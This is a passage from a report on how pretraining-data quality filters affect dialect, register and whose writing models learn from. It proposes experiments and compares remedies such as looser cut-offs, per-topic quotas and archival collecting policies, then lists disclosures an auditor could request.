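| Bottom 50% by FineWeb-Edu's classifier | Whether narrowing the pool in the opposite direction has the same effect |

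The fourth version uses the method that Wettig, Lo and colleagues used to explain benchmark gains. The last one is there because Longpre and colleagues found that toxic output rose whether they removed text from the top or the bottom of the quality scale.

The researchers would pretrain several models on each version, using a different seed for each model, then give all the models the same post-training. They would test every model before and after post-training on three things.

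Anyone testing a model's attitudes to dialect could repeat the matched comparison that Hofmann and colleagues used. Speakers of the dialect should check the texts, since automatic detectors make many mistakes.

To test the models' usual register, the researchers could ask each model to improve a few hundred chatty drafts, such as the nurse's post about bottling peaches, and count how often "I" and "you" disappear. The drafts should cover many subjects. A model can't reliably follow such a request before post-training, so at that stage the researchers would have to let it continue the drafts and measure the style of what it adds.

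To test stated values, they could ask survey questions in several wordings and with the answers in both orders. They should also score the answers in more than one way, because the differences Lu and colleagues saw in their value tests changed direction with the scoring method. Small models often can't answer multiple-choice questions at all, so Tice and colleagues included practice questions in every model's midtraining. The same approach would work here.

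The number of training runs depends on how much models vary between seeds. If s is the standard deviation between seeds and d is the true difference between two filters, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level with

runs per filter ≈ 16 × (s ÷ d)²

With the CrowS-Pairs figure of 1.21 for s, detecting a two-point difference takes about six runs per filter, and a one-point difference takes about 23. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance have a 19-point range across ten seeds, which implies a standard deviation of about 6, so detecting a two-point difference in them would take around 150 runs per filter. The researchers would therefore have to choose a few main measures in advance.

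Asking one model a question in a hundred ways measures that model precisely, but only repeated training shows how other runs could have turned out. Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee that another run will produce the same model. Chang and colleagues retrained a model twice with its original seed on different hardware and software, and the new versions resembled the original barely more than models with other seeds did.

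Thirty runs (six for each of the five versions) would be expensive at the scale Tice and colleagues used. Each of their models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip widely used to train AI, so thirty would take about 600,000. Training models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens would need about a fortieth as much computation, or around 16,000 hours for all thirty.

A rough version wouldn't require training any models, because suitable ones already exist. Chang and colleagues have released post-trained models for 25 recipes, with three pretraining runs each, and the pretrained versions are also public. Someone could give all of them the tests for dialect, register and values. With three runs per recipe, a test as noisy as CrowS-Pairs would reliably detect only differences of about 2.8 points or more. The collection also has no model trained on data that matches a filter's mix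 of topics but was chosen without its scores, so the tests couldn't separate the effects of style from those of subject matter.

A result from models this small might not hold for larger ones. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), models with 240 million parameters scored 5.0 points higher when trained on FineWeb-Edu than on RefinedWeb in tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but models with a billion parameters scored 4.4 points lower. The experiment therefore needs models of at least two sizes. If a difference changed direction between them, it would be a poor guide to commercial systems.

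Comparing the models before and after post-training would then decide between the two views. If the filters produce clearly different pretrained models but post-training shrinks the differences to the level of seed noise, post-training dominates and critics should focus on its examples. If differences in attitudes to dialect remain but differences in register disappear, the filter matters for behavior that post-training doesn't cover. If even the pretrained models differ no more than models trained on the same recipe with different seeds, any effect of the filter on these dispositions is too small for the experiment to detect, even if the filter treats writers very unequally.

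## Changing the filter and counting the cost

Filters raise benchmark scores, and few people paying for a training run would give that up. This is a common and fair objection to keeping more of the text that filters drop. Researchers have measured how several remedies affect benchmark scores, but they have rarely checked whose writing the remedies bring back.

### Loosening the cut-off

Lowering the cut-off takes no extra work, and it narrows the gaps that a strict cut-off widens. But it doesn't change how the filter ranks pages, so a developer who repeats the top-ranked pages in training will undo part of the benefit.

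The evidence conflicts on whether loosening the filter makes models worse. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) mixed DCLM's filtered corpus with its raw pool in five proportions. Models got worse as the share of raw text rose, but training on raw text without repetition still worked better than repeating strictly filtered text many times. The researchers think a moderate filter with some repetition would probably beat both.

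*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that, for German, models trained several times on small, strictly filtered selections beat models trained once on larger, less filtered ones, and were still improving after seven passes. The amount of repetition may explain the disagreement. DCLM's filter keeps 2.4% of its pool, so a model would need about 42 passes over the filtered text to train on as many tokens as the pool contains.

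Raw text also needs more computation to outperform cleaned text as the pool grows. In the experiments by Mohri and colleagues, a billion-parameter model needed about one pass over a raw sample of 670 million tokens to beat the same model trained on text cleaned by simple rules. With 2 billion tokens it needed about three passes, and with 10 billion about ten. They tested only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfit more to repeated text. This finding strengthens the case for a looser cut-off when filtering data for such models.

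A looser filter might also let in more false statements. Mohri and colleagues offer a simple model of when filtering helps with this. Suppose a share p of the pages that answer a question answer it correctly, and the filter keeps a fraction a of the correct pages and b of the wrong ones. After filtering, the correct share is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × b ÷ a)

If 90% of pages are correct before filtering and the filter keeps wrong pages at half the rate of correct ones, about 95% of the pages it keeps are correct. If it keeps both at the same rate, the share stays at 90%. GPT-3's filter doesn't seem to have distinguished reliable news from unreliable news, so loosening it probably wouldn't make the news it keeps much less accurate.

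### Separate cut-offs for each topic or format

A developer can also sort pages by topic or format, decide how much text to take from each category, and fill that amount with the category's top-scoring pages. FineWeb-Edu's filter strongly favored knowledge articles over personal blogs. Separate cut-offs for each category could change that balance, as the figures from Wettig and colleagues show.

The table compares the filter's selection with a hypothetical one that takes the same total from these two formats but keeps an equal share of each. The figures are in billions of tokens, and rounding affects some of the sums.

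| Format | In the pool | Kept with one cut-off | Kept with separate cut-offs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 45.8 | 4.9 (11%) | 8.1 (18%) | +3.3 |
| Knowledge articles | 7.2 | 4.6 (63%) | 1.3 (18%) | −3.3 |
| Both | 53.0 | 9.4 (18%) | 9.4 (18%) | 0 |

If scores in each format follow a bell curve of the same width, the average knowledge article scores about 1.6 standard deviations higher than the average blog. Keeping the same share of each format would lower the cut-off for blogs by about 0.3 standard deviations and raise it for knowledge articles by about 1.3. The filter would discard nearly three-quarters of the knowledge-article text it now keeps, and every newly discarded article would have a higher score than every newly kept blog. A developer who finds that too drastic can set quotas between the current rates and equal ones.

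This remedy helps a format, so it helps a group of writers only if they use that format. The filter would compare the nurse's post with other blog posts, but could still rank it below those that read more like encyclopedias.

Wettig and colleagues chose quotas for each combination of topic and format to raise scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, rather than testing equal rates. They then applied each filter within each combination.

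| Selection method | Average over nine tasks | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 51.6 | 30.3 | 57.5 |
| Quotas only, random pages within them | 54.6 | 32.7 | 60.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter, one cut-off | 54.2 | 34.3 | 56.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter, separate cut-offs | 56.2 | 34.2 | 62.5 |
| DCLM's filter, one cut-off | 55.1 | 33.4 | 59.0 |
| DCLM's filter, separate cut-offs | 56.1 | 33.8 | 63.1 |

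The argument from results therefore doesn't support a single cut-off, at least for models of about a billion parameters. It doesn't support treating all kinds of text equally either, because quotas set by benchmark scores also favor some kinds over others. The quotas returned food and dining to its natural 3.6% of the text, up from 1.4% under FineWeb-Edu's filter, and raised personal blogs from 16.2% to 19.7%. But they cut creative writing to 0.3% and user reviews to almost nothing.

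Finding quotas takes fairly little compute. Training the 512 very small models took about 360 hours on an H100 chip, roughly twice as long as training one of the billion-parameter models. Label errors are a possible weakness, since the format classifier disagreed with the large model it imitated on about 8% of the pages where the large model was confident.

Developers already use this kind of division. *Olmix* (2026) splits DCLM's corpus into the same 24 topics and judges mixtures by 52 tasks covering mathematics, code and commonsense questions. Those tasks are unlikely to reveal the loss of a dialect or a region's writing. *Olmo 3* sets topic quotas and repeats the best pages, which consistently beat a flat cut-off in its developers' tests.

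### Why cut-offs by author group are seldom possible

The most direct remedy would be to lower the cut-off for each group whose writing the filter underrates, but developers rarely know who wrote a page, and guessing from the text works badly. In C4, the dialect detector gave about 1,040 texts a probability of at least 0.8 of being in African American English. Based on how often annotators found the dialect in a sample, only about 310 of them contain it. Lowering the cut-off for all 1,040 would mostly let through lists of rappers and search terms.

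Guessing the race or class of millions of people from their writing would also create a sensitive dataset that none of them had agreed to. Separate cut-offs are more practical for sources that already record who their writers are, such as a community archive whose contributors describe themselves.

### Combining reference sets and scorers

Since filters disagree so much about which pages are good, a developer can use several. *QuaDMix* (2025) merges several quality scores into one, ranks each document against others in its domain, and uses the rank to set how often the document appears in training. One setting adds randomness so that some documents from every part of the ranking get in.

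Merging scores can skew the result when the scorers share a preference. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) warns that unaddressed correlations between scorers bias the combined score and make the selected text less diverse. Suppose a developer adds three scores with equal spread, intending to weight them equally. Two reward an encyclopedic style and have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, while the third rewards clear explanation and is uncorrelated with either. Style in effect gets two thirds of the weight, so the total has a correlation of 0.87 with each style score but only 0.46 with the third.

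Averaging the scores favors pages that every scorer rates as acceptable. Keeping any page that one scorer ranks highly gives unusual writing a better chance, but it also lets in more of each scorer's mistakes.

According to *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025), developers rarely combine quality scores with measures of diversity on trillions of tokens because doing so takes so much computation. Diversity is much harder to calculate than quality because it depends on what else is in the selection, while a quality score depends only on the page being scored.

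### Replacing word lists with classifiers

A classifier that reads the surrounding text can keep an article about safe sex that C4's word list would remove. It could also keep some of the dialect grammar that the list removes. *Data Caricatures* reports that sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", were the most common dialect feature in C4 before the list was applied, but were far less prominent afterwards.

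However, classifiers can have the same bias. Toxicity classifiers were among the filters that gave lower scores to texts labeled African American. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the relative gap between Western women and Western men was larger for Dolma's classifier than for C4's list.

Running a neural classifier on every page also takes a lot of compute. A developer could avoid most of that by running it only on pages that match the list. For C4, the classifier would check about 30 million documents instead of 395 million. This would keep harmless pages that the list alone would remove, but it would still miss hateful pages that contain no listed word.

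### Adding transcripts, oral histories and books

Changing a filter's cut-off can't recover writing that isn't in the pool. Transcripts of everyday speech are an obvious addition because most of the filters in *Data Caricatures* scored them above tweets and lyrics in the same dialect, but it would be difficult to get enough of them. The 11,787 passages in that experiment averaged about 60 words or tokens each, for a total of roughly 700,000. DCLM's filtered corpus has about 3.8 trillion tokens, more than five million times as many. Even repeating each transcript a hundred times in training would bring transcripts to only about one token in 54,000.

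Recording and digitizing oral histories could add more. *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) describes programs that sent equipment to rural areas so that people could digitize old audio and video. Library books are much easier to get in bulk, but they leave out work that publishers didn't publish or librarians didn't collect.

Adding new sources can raise or lower benchmark scores. Scores fell when DCLM's developers added a mix of books, Wikipedia and other sources. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* had better results from adding code, which it concluded was scarce in web text kept by DCLM's filter. The code was selected for variety, and the resulting model had a prediction error on code of 63.66, compared with 65.96 for a model trained on web text selected for variety plus unfiltered code. The model trained on the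 selected code also did better on text comprehension.

Loosening the filter to keep more dialect text can also let in more caricature, because companies' imitations of dialect would get through along with people's own writing. Interview transcripts mostly avoid this problem, but speakers who agreed to talk to a linguist may not want a company to train on their words.

The same goes for ordinary web pages. The nurse wrote for people who wanted to bottle peaches, and she might be glad a filter dropped her post. Jo and Gebru point to Mukurtu, a system that lets Indigenous communities mark material as sensitive and control who can see and share it. Contributors to a training corpus could attach similar labels, but a developer can't easily control which users have access to what a model has learned.

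Some African American users also prefer chatbots that answer in mainstream English. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) used three language models to rewrite the chatbot's side of 100 conversations in light, medium and heavy African American English. Twelve university students who regularly used the dialect rated the text. Mainstream English consistently scored best, with especially large leads on trustworthiness and suitability for the chatbot's role. But when the chatbot's answers were spoken, eight students rated mainstream wording higher in an African American voice than in a standard American one.

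These small groups came from one university, and they judged finished conversations instead of talking to the chatbots. They may also have been rejecting bad imitations of dialect. The heavy versions averaged more than three respellings per turn to suggest pronunciation, and raters commented that most of the models sounded like a young man, though the researchers had asked for a middle-aged woman. Better training text might fix some of these problems, and it could help a model understand questions in dialect whether or not it answers in dialect.

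### Choosing pages by their traced effect

Data attribution tries to measure how much each page contributed to something a model does. For a page z and a test score f, the quantity of interest is

f(model trained without z) − f(model trained with z)

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every page, so researchers estimate these effects.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such estimates to find reusable rules. A developer would trace an ability to the pages that supported it, look for a property those pages share, and train on more pages that have it. If that helped, the developer would build a filter that detects the property with little compute. For example, someone who wanted a model to understand a dialect could start with a comprehension test written by its speakers.

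An experiment on toxicity by Coalson and colleagues shows how tracing a model's behavior to its training documents can go wrong. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest estimated influence cut a small model's toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half the documents cut it by 33%, but the model's perplexity on ordinary text got 21% worse, and its score on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, fell by 13%. The document scores had mixed the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and odd words in harmless text.

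The researchers then penalized only about 2% of tokens during training, which cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency. This is much better for the writers than deleting their pages, because the rest of each page stays in the training text.

Matlin and colleagues ran no new experiments. They say their proposal fails if rules found by attribution don't beat less compute-intensive filters on new text when total compute is equal, including the compute used to find the rules. A model may also learn little more from pages that helped it earlier. And a developer who traces only exam scores will end up with another filter for exam-like text.

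### Borrowing the collecting policies of archives

Jo and Gebru argue that machine learning researchers collect whatever text is easily available, while archivists first decide what a collection is for. At the Hoover Archives, which they use as an example, a mission statement sets the subject and a more specific policy covers what to collect and where to look. Archivists then appraise each possible acquisition for relevance, rarity and authenticity, and may later discard individual items that are irrelevant or raise privacy concerns. They record these decisions so that later researchers can find out why something is missing.

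Archives have biases too. Jo and Gebru acknowledge that traditional archives concentrated on governments and elites until social history took off in the 1960s. The curators of early British newspaper scans had clear aims but still under-represented Neutral papers. A collection policy lets outsiders compare what curators set out to collect with what they collected, even though it doesn't prevent bias.

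The labor required is a harder problem. At one minute per document, a curator working full time would need about 26,000 years to review the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final mix, but less than two years to review a reference set of 200,000 examples, like IBM's. Developers could therefore write a collecting policy for the reference set or grading prompt and appraise those examples by hand, even though they can't appraise the pool that way.

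Libraries have also shared costs through consortia, and Jo and Gebru suggest that data collectors do the same. They note that critics have accused library consortia of bureaucracy and unequal power among members, and that technology companies may not want to share valuable data.

### What developers disclose in 2026

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 openly available models or groups of models against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The average score was 8.9. Models released with training code and data information scored between 14 and 18, while those released with only their weights scored between 1 and 10. They did not include models that companies offer only as a service.

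Developers often released less information with newer models. Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases and rose in six. DeepSeek's first three entries each scored 6, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 2026, scored 3. The information disclosed can also change while the total score stays the same. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but the newer model gained credit on three criteria, including its mix of subject domains, and lost it on three others.

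Only three of the 41 entries met the criterion for describing the mix of domains, and only two met the one for languages. Of the 27 entries with only open weights, ten adequately listed their data processing methods and six explained how they carried them out. None of the 24 criteria covers an auditor's main question, which is how much of each group's writing a filter removed, so even a perfect score wouldn't answer it.

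*CuraWeb* (2026) is a better model for part of this because it charts each subject domain's share before and after both the rules and the classifiers, and shows what the rules removed. Its Gopher rules removed pages fairly evenly across domains, whereas Lucy and colleagues found that similar rules removed fashion pages at more than twice the rate of law pages. Auditors therefore need figures for the pipeline they are auditing, even when its rules have a familiar name.

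An auditor should ask a developer for:

- the reference set, or the grading prompt, the name of the grading model and a sample of its grades
- the classifier, the cut-off for each category and the number of times pages at each score appear in training
- the number of documents and tokens left after each step, by language, topic and format
- a random sample of the pages each step rejected, with their scores
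- retention rates for writing of known origin, measured at the cut-offs used in training
- separate totals for pages kept as written and pages rewritten by a model
- benchmark results for the looser filters the developer tried and turned down
- a statement of which descriptions from earlier releases still apply
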